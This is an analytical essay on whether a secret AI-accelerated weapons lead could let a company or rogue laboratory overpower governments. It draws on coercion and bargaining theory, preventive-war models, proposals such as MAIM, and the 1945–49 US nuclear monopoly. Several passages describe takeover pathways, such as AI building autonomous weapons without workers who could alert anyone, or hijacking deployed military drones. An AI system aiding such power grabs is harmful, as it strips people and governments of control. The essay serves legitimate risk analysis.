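# Could a secret lead in weapons research let a private group or rogue laboratory overpower governments?

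## What overpowering a government would require

A first-mover advantage is the benefit of having a capability before rivals do. In weapons, an extreme case would be a lead so great that its owner could overrule governments. This is now a possibility for private organisations as well as states, mainly because companies lead the development of artificial intelligence (AI), which may speed up weapons research.

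Suppose a laboratory of a few hundred people has a working prototype of a weapon that nobody else has. The country's government still commands an army and a police force, its courts can still freeze the laboratory's bank accounts, and its ministers may not know that the prototype exists. Quite a lot must still happen before that government obeys the laboratory, and people who disagree about the danger may be picturing different parts of that process.

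### Two terms for a winning lead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme case. An actor has this advantage when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", a definition Mateusz quotes in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps including safety from any present or future attack, so an actor could have the means to kill millions of people and still be far from dominating the world.

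Overpowering one government would take less than the world domination in Bostrom's definition. Even if no company could dominate the world, one might still be able to take over a country.

The other term, "decisive wonder weapon", describes the weapon itself. Jim Mitre, a vice president of the research organisation RAND, testified to a United States Senate subcommittee in March 2025 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of mental tasks. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, warned that AGI might lead to the sudden appearance of such a weapon. His example was a program so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that its first attack would leave the enemy unable to respond with a cyberattack of its own. He called this a "splendid first cyber strike",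 after the nuclear strategists' "splendid first strike", which would destroy every weapon the enemy could retaliate with. The example is narrower than the phrase "wonder weapon" suggests, because the victim would lose its ability to retaliate by computer but not necessarily its missiles or infantry.

### Force, threats and retaliation

Much of the vocabulary for what a weapon does to an opponent comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. "The Diplomacy of Violence", the first chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966), separates brute force from coercion. Using brute force means taking what one wants whatever the other side would prefer, but it can only achieve things that need no cooperation. Schelling remarks that by force alone we cannot even lead a horse to water; we have to drag it, and it still will not drink. Similarly, destroying a finance ministry with a new weapon would not get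 its staff to collect taxes for the attackers.

Coercion influences an opponent's choices and takes two forms. Deterrence means using a threat to stop an opponent from acting. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) gives the example of a sign outside a house that advertises its burglar alarm. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, means using a threat to make an opponent do something, such as surrender territory or change policy. In 1956, for example, President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel halt their military operations against Egypt.

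Compellence is usually harder than deterrence, and Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, explains why with two cars. If I park across your path, I need do nothing more, and you decide whether to collide. If you want me to move, you have to build up so much speed that you can no longer stop and only I can prevent the crash. You also need a deadline, a way to tell me how far to move, and a believable promise that you will not demand another mile afterwards. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time. That figure comes from research on coercion between states, so it doesn't show whether a laboratory with no diplomatic record and no history of keeping its promises would do worse, or would do better because its novelty frightened people into complying.

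Schelling also retells an episode from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* that fits a private group rather well. A chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks unharmed past London police who know who he is. He keeps one hand in his pocket on the trigger of a bomb, and the police believe he would set it off. The threat lets one man deter the police, but it does not make the British government do anything.

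Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after an attack. A nuclear missile submarine hidden at sea provides it, because the submarine could still destroy an enemy's cities after the enemy had destroyed every base in the submarine's home country.

### Six conditions

An organisation that sets out to overpower a government has to meet six conditions. Failure at any one of them is enough to fail.

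1. Discover the weapon. The organisation needs a design that works, and needs it well before anyone else. Lead time is the calendar time between one actor reaching a capability and the next actor reaching it, and it limits how long the organisation has for everything else. Some writers expect an AI research feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, to make a short lead worth far more. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations*, observes that the top AI companies have been within a few months of one another, and argues that in a fast loop the same few months would mean a much wider gap in capability.

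2. Hide the work until the target can no longer stop it. The most important party to hide from is usually the host government, the government with jurisdiction over the territory where the organisation has its people and facilities. A secret build-out means designing and manufacturing a military force without the host government noticing in time to stop it. That is a good deal more than keeping a design confidential, because factories need deliveries, electricity and staff.

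3. Turn the discovery into fielded weapons. A fielded weapon is one that exists in useful numbers, with delivery systems and trained operators, as opposed to a design or prototype. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, imagines an AGI with a brilliant idea for drone swarms. Somebody still has to set up factories and production processes and make a thousand small decisions along the way, and an armed force then has to make thousands more before it can use the result. Mitre draws a similar lesson from the history of military innovation, in which the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than getting to the breakthrough first.

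4. Survive a response. The target can arrest people, seize equipment, cut off power or bomb the site. A state that sees a rival pulling ahead may also launch a preventive attack, an attack made now because it expects the opponent to be stronger later. Mateusz raises this possibility for China, should its leaders come to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage through AI.

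5. Defeat or coerce the target. Here secrecy turns into a handicap. A government cannot give in to a threat it has never heard of, so an organisation that wants to coerce has to reveal at least part of what it has, and from then on the target can prepare. Using the weapon without warning avoids the problem, but then the weapon must win by brute force.

6. Hold on to the result. A sufficiently strong army can remove a government, install another and control what follows, as Biddle notes, though at such cost that states keep this for extreme situations. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far more powerful than its opponents and still, in his judgement, failed to get the political outcome it wanted. Other countries may also intervene. *Will there be an AI hegemon* (2026) describes would-be conquerors, Napoleon's France among them, who at first moved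 faster than their opponents could coordinate, and who typically failed once their expansion slowed and the threatened states had time to form coalitions.

The organisation must meet every condition, so its odds of success fall with each one. If there were six independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, the overall chance would be about 26 per cent. The steps are not independent, so this calculation could be badly misleading. A big enough lead would help with almost all of them, because it would shorten the time the organisation spends in hiding, blunt the response and make its threats more believable. The AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed Bostrom's chapter in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start seizing the world's resources without serious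 repercussions, except after a rapid jump in capability that took the world by surprise.

AI could also weaken some of these conditions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes two ways around the difficulty of fielding weapons. AI systems might develop autonomous weapons without human workers who could alert anybody. Or a small group might hack into robots and drones that the state's military had already deployed, so it would not need to manufacture its own. The report also argues that AI could remove a check on those who hold power. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate, but AI might be able to replace them. Both arguments assume AI far more capable than what existed when Forethought published the report, including robots that can fully replace human soldiers.

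### Three different targets

Governments differ greatly in how hard they would be to overpower. A weak foreign state may have a small army, little control over its own territory and no means of retaliating abroad, so an outside group might defeat it with ordinary weapons. The group would probably have more trouble afterwards, when it had to deal with neighbours, allies and a population that had not chosen its new rulers.

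Hiding from the host government and surviving its response would be hardest, because it has the laboratory's address, its tax records and legal power over its staff. But taking power may require surprisingly little force. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could keep the rest of the armed forces from intervening. A group that seized a capital this way would not have to defeat the national army in battle.

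The obstacle to overpowering a nuclear-armed great power is retaliation. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, illustrates the effect of nuclear weapons with North Korea, which is not a great power. It has less than half the population of South Korea and 7 per cent of that of the United States, and a far smaller economy than either. Before nuclear weapons, a state like that would have been close to helpless against a determined major power unless it had a strong ally. Its nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion, even though the United States has thousands more warheads. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where size and strength decide, and conflict between nuclear states to an auction, where each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A new weapon that gave a group superior military strength would therefore not automatically let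 it prevail against a nuclear-armed state.

One government can belong in more than one of these categories. For an American AI company, the host government is also a nuclear-armed great power. Cotra suggests that such a company could keep its most advanced AI to itself and rapidly develop weapons that would threaten the American military. Nuclear missiles are of little use against an opponent near one's own cities, so the threat of retaliation protects a state much less from a coup than from a foreign invasion.

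### Who holds the lead

A private actor is a company, movement or armed group that is not part of a government. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who named AI companies themselves as "the next tier of risk" after discussing authoritarian governments. His reasons included their data centres, expertise and daily contact with enormous numbers of users. Mitre observed, in remarks accompanying his testimony, that government is not developing this technology.

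"Rogue state laboratory" can mean a government laboratory acting outside its government's control, or the laboratory of a government that defies other states. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* explains that the Security Council's resolution on weapons of mass destruction defines a non-State actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". By that definition, a government laboratory whose director acts outside official control is a non-State actor, like a private group, even though the state pays its staff. The laboratory of a defiant government is not, because it is doing what its government wants.

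A defiant government's laboratory has to hide only from foreign intelligence services, and it has an army to protect it and use what it invents. A laboratory outside its government's control starts with state equipment and materials, but it works among colleagues and officials who may report it. A company has to buy or build nearly everything and has no army. Evidence about one of these actors may therefore be of little use in judging another. In the same 2014 discussion, Grace conceded that the United States might have dominated the world with its early monopoly on the atomic bomb, but thought that any small group inside the country would have struggled to do the same.

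### Which conditions the evidence can test

No known case shows a private group meeting all six conditions with a new class of weapon, so the evidence has to come from sources that each cover only some of them. Discovery is the hardest condition to study because the weapon does not exist yet. Models of AI-accelerated research can estimate how quickly a lead might grow, given assumptions about the speed of the feedback loop. Clandestine weapons programmes provide evidence about hiding and about turning a design into a fielded weapon, but the record omits programmes that were never found. Comparisons of other technological leads can indicate how long fielding takes and how soon rivals catch up.

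Strategic theory offers reasons why threats work or fail, and the American nuclear monopoly is a real case of one actor holding a weapon that no other had, though that actor was a state with a large army. The history of private armies shows whether a non-state group can defeat a government and keep what it has taken, but those armies used weapons that other people also had. Exercises and forecasts record how informed people expect governments to respond, which may differ from what governments do under pressure. Current dealings between AI companies and states show how host governments treat powerful firms, but so far no such firm has threatened them with a weapon.

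## What strategic theory says about using a lead

If a laboratory with a working weapon cannot get what it wants from a government by brute force, it needs compellence, the use of threats to make the government act. Ministers must believe that the laboratory will strike if they refuse and hold back if they comply. Schelling pointed out that a threat to shoot a man if he takes another step stops him only if he thinks that standing still will save him, because otherwise he has nothing to gain by stopping.

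### Making the threat and the promise believable

Other governments can judge a state's threats by counting its ships and remembering how it behaved in earlier crises, but a laboratory starts with little more than its word. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explains why adversaries have reason to doubt each other's word. War harms both sides, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. They can fail to reach it because each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each gains by exaggerating. In one of his models, a state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand of another, and only the second state knows how much harm a war would do to it. Letting the second state announce anything it likes beforehand changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, because a state that dreaded fighting would claim to be just as ready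 for it as one that did not.

A demonstration is more credible than a claim, because a bluffer could not stage one. If the laboratory disabled a satellite by a method nobody had seen before, the government would learn that the weapon works, but not how many more the laboratory had or whether its staff were willing to use them on their own country.

It would be even harder for the laboratory to make a believable promise that it would not demand more later. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad in a European war. Fearon writes that the Finns refused largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a damaging war that both had wished to avoid. A government facing a laboratory would have the same worry, because giving up control of a power station or an army base would leave the laboratory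 stronger when it made its next demand.

Private parties usually solve this problem with contracts and courts. States have no court that can enforce a bargain between them or, in Fearon's phrase, threaten them with "jail". Within a country, the government runs the jails, so the laboratory could hardly enforce an amnesty by suing the government. It also could not safely reassure the government by handing over the weapon, because the police could then arrest everyone involved.

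A lot depends on what the laboratory demands. Safe passage out of the country or a single payment can be granted once, and granting it gives the laboratory little power to demand more. If the laboratory demands continuing obedience, the government has to trust its restraint every day from then on. Overpowering a government means demanding continuing obedience, and that is the demand a private actor is least able to back with a credible promise of restraint. An established company might do a little better than an underground group because it has customers and a reputation to lose, but it would already have lost most of that reputation by threatening its own government.

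### Weapons that depend on secrecy

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, but keeps it secret, so it cannot deter an attack. *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, by the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long (2017), uses the film to introduce the problem that revealing a weapon can make it useless. A tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but what Green and Long call a clandestine capability may stop working. Their examples include alleged American techniques for disabling North Korean missiles before launch. If North Korea understood which weaknesses the techniques exploited, it could fix them.

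Secrecy is a handicap for anyone who wants to coerce, because the target will probably not believe that a secret weapon exists without proof. But providing proof may destroy the weapon's value. During the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and its leaders kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets anyway, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability.

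Green and Long propose two tests for deciding what to reveal: whether the owner has other ways of doing the same thing, and how easily the adversary could respond. An alleged American programme of the early 1980s called CANOPY WING, meant to interfere with Soviet command systems, failed both tests. It was irreplaceable, and the Soviets could have closed the gaps fairly easily. The United States kept it secret. It was much freer with its recordings of Soviet air-defence radio traffic after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Listening in was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), Green and Long conclude that states in a long peacetime competition are more likely to signal a secret capability when it could be duplicated and when the adversary's ability to counter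 it is in doubt.

A laboratory whose whole advantage is one invention fails the uniqueness test almost by definition, because it has nothing in reserve if the target finds a countermeasure. Its leverage then depends on how hard the invention is to counter. Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" would work poorly for coercion, since a warning would prompt the victim to look for the vulnerabilities it relied on. A weapon that relied on destructive power would remain much more effective after disclosure. Knowing about the atomic bomb, for example, did not protect a city from it.

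The holder of a secret weapon can soften the dilemma by revealing what the weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets learn that the technology was real and, according to one of the campaign's architects, mixed false technical information into what they collected. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* includes the F-117 and B-2 among its case studies of how governments reveal new capabilities for strategic effect. But few laboratories have a counterintelligence service, and the American deception relied on stolen knowledge of what Soviet intelligence was looking for and on an officer who helped to snare a Soviet attaché.

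A side that keeps its military strength secret may also fail to win concessions without fighting. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia refused them, and Japan attacked. Fearon explains that the Japanese could not just announce how good their forces were, because the Russians had no reason to believe them. Revealing how they planned to win might have made them lose.

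Fearon also models weapons that are useful mainly when used first. He imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust one. In the model, the advantage of striking first is the difference between a side's chance of winning when it attacks and its chance when it defends. If that advantage exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful bargain can hold. Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains real wars. European leaders had extreme views about the advantage of attacking first in July 1914, but he does not find them reasoning that someone would attack whatever settlement they reached. A laboratory whose weapon worked only by surprise would come closer to the extreme case than any of their armies did.

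### Why a government might attack early

A government that sees such a weapon coming can act before it is threatened. Fearon describes preventive war as a commitment problem, in which the side that is growing stronger cannot commit itself to moderation later. A simplified version of this problem has two periods, and whatever is in dispute is worth 1 in each.

Suppose the government would win a fight with probability *p* today. If the laboratory finishes its weapon, this probability falls to *p* − *D* in the second period, so *D* is the strength the government loses by waiting. A fight reduces the government's payoff by *c* in the period when it happens. If the government attacks today and wins, it controls both periods, so attacking today has an expected payoff of 2*p* − *c*.

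Now suppose the government waits. Today the laboratory can offer at most everything, which is worth 1. In the second period it will offer only enough to make fighting pointless, which is *p* − *D* − *c*. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + *p* − *D* − *c*. The term *c* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the government does better by attacking whenever *p* + *D* is greater than 1.

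The following numbers are illustrative, with *p* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.1.

| Loss of strength from waiting (*D*) | Value of attacking now | Most that waiting can be worth | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.25 | Attack |
| 0.02 | 1.8 | 1.83 | Wait |

The government in this example fears the peace it would have to accept once the laboratory was stronger, even if it does not expect the laboratory to attack. Neither side is mistaken or especially greedy. In Fearon's own version, which runs over endless periods, the cost of war does hold an attacker back, but it matters less the more a state cares about the future. A patient state might therefore attack over quite a small decline in its power.

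The condition is also much easier to meet for a host government than for a rival of equal strength. An equal rival, with *p* = 0.5, would attack only if waiting would lower its chance of winning by more than 50 percentage points. A government that is 95 per cent sure of beating an unfinished project has reason to act if waiting would lower its chance by more than 5 points.

Concealment takes this option away. Suppose that the true value of *D* is 0.6 but the government believes it is 0.02. It waits, expecting 1.83, and ends up with 1.25. But if the government suspects that the dangerous programme exists, it has to average the two rows of the table, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. With these numbers, attacking becomes the better choice once it puts the chance of a dangerous programme above about 5 per cent. A real government would have less drastic options than an attack, such as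 sending inspectors, so a much weaker suspicion might be enough to make it investigate.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalised the argument by showing that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind preventive wars, attacks driven by first-strike advantages, and disputes over things that confer future power, such as the Golan Heights. He described a related mechanism between factions inside one country, which cannot commit themselves to a division of what the country has. A company's situation with its host government resembles this more than it resembles a war between states. Powell also noted that a state may fight because guarding against a threat indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate it, even if the threat is not growing.

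History supports the argument only in part. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not have credibly promised to go easy on Austria in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon nevertheless thinks preventive motives were only one of several causes that together made the war more likely. The models also imply that a rising side should keep the peace while its strength grows. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan were weak and rising before the Second World War and went to war anyway. A laboratory with a growing lead therefore might not wait until the lead was complete.

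One peaceful option for a rising side is to give away some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. An AI company could do something similar by giving its government access to its best systems, so that *D* stays small. But doing this would mean giving up on overpowering the government.

### Three proposals for the AI race

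Several writers have applied this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They mostly have the United States and China in mind, and they give different advice on how to deal with a sudden loss of relative strength.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons to avoid one. They grant, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states know this. To provide that advantage, the system would have to undermine nuclear deterrence, and its capability would have to jump very fast, since otherwise rivals would keep up or intervene. But every rival would then have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. Rivals could erase the lead by stealing the research,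 and if they could not steal it, they might resort to force.

On this view the race is a trust dilemma. Each state most prefers mutual restraint, but would rather race than be the only one holding back. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is more than about 11 per cent, which is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections need not be perfect.

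The weak point is the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If it were 11, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, and trust would not help. A RAND newsletter reports a study in which the AI race could take that form, with each country fearing that a slowdown would give the other a decisive edge. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared dangers to his models of the race, including misuse and AI systems with the wrong goals, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. So the disagreement is mainly about how bad it would be to win. Katzke and Futerman think it would be very bad, because the winner might lose control of its system, or lose its democracy to whoever did control it, possibly a company or a project leader. A company that hoped to rule would count gaining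 that power as a success, so the argument for restraint is less persuasive to the actor that governments would most need to restrain.

Analysts also disagree about inspections. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is poorly suited to arms control because military and civilian systems are often identical and are used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general, but reply that a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres. They concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change that.

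In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, warn that a state alone with superintelligence could acquire superweapons and a "strategic monopoly" on power. They propose to deter this through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name modelled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, summarises the means as cyberattacks on data centres, or even physical strikes on the computers and energy supplies used for training.

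This is the preventive attack from the two-period model, turned into a standing threat. The threat is believable for the same reason the attack is rational, and if it works, nobody has to carry it out. But rivals must be able to see when a bid for dominance is under way, and an analysis from the Modern War Institute at West Point raises the serious objection that they may not be able to. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic device, British and American aircraft collected radioactive samples on filter papers, and even then some senior American officials did not want to believe it. Superintelligence would leave no such trace, and people might take some time to agree that it had arrived. Visible data centres help only a little, because a picture of a building does not show what the computers inside are doing.

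Other critics doubt that rivals would want to sabotage the leader, or that threatening to do so is wise. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then use the technology more effectively, which would make sabotage self-defeating. He adds that attackers might keep cyberattacks or sabotage covert, which makes it hard to deter them by threatening punishment. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critic calls MAIM compelling but objects to a world in which great powers threaten preventive war to control AI, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

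In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) mainly argue for resilience, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as these appear. In the model's terms, they want to shrink *D*. If a rival's breakthrough subtracts little from the defender's strength, the defender has less reason to attack early and the rival gains less by making the breakthrough first.

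Resilience depends on defenders having time to adapt, a condition that Katzke and Futerman set out, and a sudden enough leap would not give them any. Nor can a country harden itself against a weapon that no one has yet imagined. Mueller wrote in 2025 that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and assumed that economies and armed forces would then take more than a few years to adopt it widely. If either period is much shorter, relying on resilience looks less safe. But unlike the other proposals, a government can pursue resilience without knowing who is ahead. Resilience would also give some protection against a secret private project as well as a foreign one, whereas an agreement between Washington and Beijing would bind only its signatories.

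Under MAIM, a company racing for its own advantage could attract sabotage from foreign governments, which would have little reason to care whether a ministry or shareholders owned the data centre. The host government might then be drawn into a conflict over a project it did not control.

### Could a new weapon cancel nuclear retaliation?

Most of these arguments assume that a lead could become decisive even against a nuclear power. Fearon thinks this is unlikely, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. The side with the lead would need either a first strike that left the victim unable to retaliate or an almost perfect defence against whatever survived.

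A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time. That would take thousands of uncertain steps that the attacker could never rehearse against the real target. Suppose an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and that the chances are independent. It would destroy all ten about 90 per cent of the time. That leaves roughly one chance in ten that at least one submarine survives to destroy the attacker's cities, before counting any other weapons.

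An attack on the computers and radios that control nuclear forces looks cheaper, but Fearon notes that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with physical strikes or overthrow the government. The victim could also isolate its command systems more strictly from outside networks. The builder of a perfect shield would have to contend with missiles that change course unpredictably, large numbers of decoys, and weapons that do not arrive by missile. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that if AI ever made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the great powers could move their missile submarines into lakes such as Superior and Baikal.

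According to the Modern War Institute's analysis, advanced AI might find submarines from their wakes or from tiny disturbances in sea temperature, and might locate mobile launchers much faster than analysts can now. But the same AI could run fleets of decoy submarines or feed false images into an enemy's satellites, so the analysis treats this as a new phase in an old competition between hiders and finders. It concludes that decisive leads in this competition may be short and hard to recognise while they last.

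An attacker planning to exploit a secret lead needs to know that it has one before the other side adapts. Fearon's case is strong when the defender has time to respond, but weaker during a sudden jump in capability. He partly acknowledges this when he says that time lags could matter for conventional forces, and he makes an explicit exception for AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. He expects the more likely danger to be a crisis in which each side fears that the other may strike first. Such a crisis requires only that both sides believe retaliation has become less certain.

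Fearon infers from this that AGI would give its owner only limited power to coerce a nuclear state. The huge American advantage over North Korea has not persuaded the Kim regime to stop building nuclear weapons. But the inference concerns two states, each with a homeland the other can hit, and does not apply to a group inside the country it wants to control.

### An opponent without a country

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening a state's territory and population, and a private group has neither. If a small organisation used a weapon anonymously, or from several countries at once, the victim might have nothing to retaliate against. Fearon therefore worries more about individuals and non-state groups using biological or chemical weapons than about states using them, because mutual deterrence helps restrain states. Hendrycks and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about rogue actors,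 and would rely on denying them dangerous capabilities.

Having no country is also a great weakness for a private group or rogue laboratory. A state that wants to stop a foreign weapons programme may have to cross a border and risk a war, whereas a government can send the police to a laboratory on its own territory. The laboratory has no army or treaty allies to defend it, and arresting its staff does not cause a nuclear crisis. Fearon suggests that manufacturing and delivery have been an obstacle for non-state groups, partly because industrial-scale work is easier to detect.

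Arrest stops working, however, once the group can do terrible damage before the police reach it, as Conrad's chemist could on a small scale. The balance may therefore change abruptly. Early on, the government wins almost any confrontation with little loss. If weapons are later dispersed, with people or machines ready to use them, a raid could set off the attack it was meant to prevent.

A large company falls somewhere between an underground group and a state in how easily it can be deterred. A government can threaten to seize its executives' homes and fortunes and to imprison its employees, most of whom presumably want to avoid prison. These threats are unlikely to deter leaders who are confident of winning, since a government that no longer exists cannot prosecute them, but they may still deter the engineers those leaders need. A group protected by a foreign government escapes arrest, but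 the victim can then hold that country responsible.

### What the models assume

The two-period example treats the government and the laboratory as if each were one person. But a minister may want to raid the laboratory while the army wants to buy its product, and one frightened employee can end the laboratory's secrecy. Powell notes that in his account of domestic factions, states would not fight if they were unitary actors. The example also assumes that the two sides agree on *p* and *D*, although nobody can know the odds of winning against a weapon that has never been used. Fearon similarly notes that AI forecasts of war would have no real test data behind them.

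Even where there is a historical record, it does not always match the theory. If leaders were uncertain about each other's military strength, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes convince them that the rival is stronger than they thought. Fearon wrote in 1995 that he knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in an international crisis, though they often revised their opinion of a rival's willingness to fight.

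Even with better data, strategic theory may be unable to predict whether a war will break out. In *War Is in the Error Term*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that a theory of this kind can give sufficient conditions for war only if it leaves the outbreak partly to chance. If both sides could see that a war was certain and how it would end, they would have every reason to settle beforehand. A model can therefore show why a sudden secret lead is dangerous, but the probability that a particular government would surrender, negotiate or send in the police has to be estimated by other means.

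## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for 49 months. It tested the first one in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, dropped two on Japan that August, and kept its monopoly until the Soviet Union's first test on 29 August 1949. No other episode comes as close to testing what a lead in a revolutionary weapon is worth. The United States also had a large navy, allies in Europe and the world's biggest economy, so a private group with the same weapon probably could not have achieved anything the United States could not.

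### What the bomb took to build

Strictly, the Manhattan Project was the production programme that began in late 1942, not the earlier research on nuclear fission, as Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* explains. The programme took about two and a half years to reach its first test and cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Its workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, most of whom were building or running factories rather than doing physics. Scientists designed the bombs at Los Alamos in New Mexico, and huge plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State made the nuclear material.

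Private companies did much of this work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But no company could have paid for the whole project, which cost $2 billion, or about ten years of profit for General Motors, then the country's largest manufacturer. The government was also the only lawful customer.

Other government contributions required a state's powers as well as its money. The government forced farmers and townspeople off the land at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It gave the project priority over other wartime users of scarce materials, and when copper ran short, the Treasury lent more than 14,000 tons of silver. Censors asked newspapers not to discuss the project, and the Army Air Forces supplied the bombers. Money would be the easiest of these contributions for a private organisation to replace, since the largest technology companies now spend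 $35 billion on buildings and equipment within months.

### Secrecy and espionage

Inside the United States the secrecy mostly held. Few workers knew what they were making. A handful of congressional leaders learned of the project in 1944 so that they could get its funding approved without debate, and almost everyone else in Congress voted for it unknowingly. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about one of the plants in 1943 but dropped the matter when the Secretary of War asked him to. He got a full account only in April 1945, after becoming president.

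The Manhattan Project shows that an organisation can hide an enormous construction programme, at least in wartime, but in this case the US government was hiding its own work. A company would have to conceal its factories from the same police, censors and tax officials who protected the project.

Despite the bomb project's secrecy, Soviet intelligence received information from Los Alamos through Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team; Theodore Hall, a young American physicist; and David Greenglass, an Army machinist. When Truman met Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945, he only hinted that he had a new weapon, according to a book review in American Scientist. Stalin's spies had already been reporting on the project for years.

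Historians generally estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years on its first atomic bomb, though some put it a little higher. The time saved can't be measured precisely because the country had good physicists of its own, who still had to check what the spies sent, and it still had to find uranium and build an industry to process it. David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, dates the crash programme to a decree that Stalin signed on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. In an interview with the Nuclear Museum, he said that most of the project's key scientists came from Leningrad, where physicists had begun studying fission before the war. The first Soviet test came twenty months later than the Soviet government's target but several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan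 Project, had expected the Soviet Union to need twenty years.

Without Soviet spies, the monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four. The extra time would have mattered more than the earlier years because the American stockpile was growing fast by then.

Secrecy also hindered the people who were supposed to use the bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the programme from the Army in January 1947. By March it had approved 124 security clearances and had a backlog of more than 3,200, so the Air Forces could not get mechanics cleared to modify their bombers. One manufacturer delivered a new bomber that could not carry the bomb because nobody had been allowed to tell the company its size. The historian Vojtech Mastny concludes that Soviet intelligence had accurate information about American fighting strength, including the number of bombs, so Moscow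 may have known the size of the arsenal better than many of the American officers who were planning to use it.

### Bombs, aircraft, crews and bases

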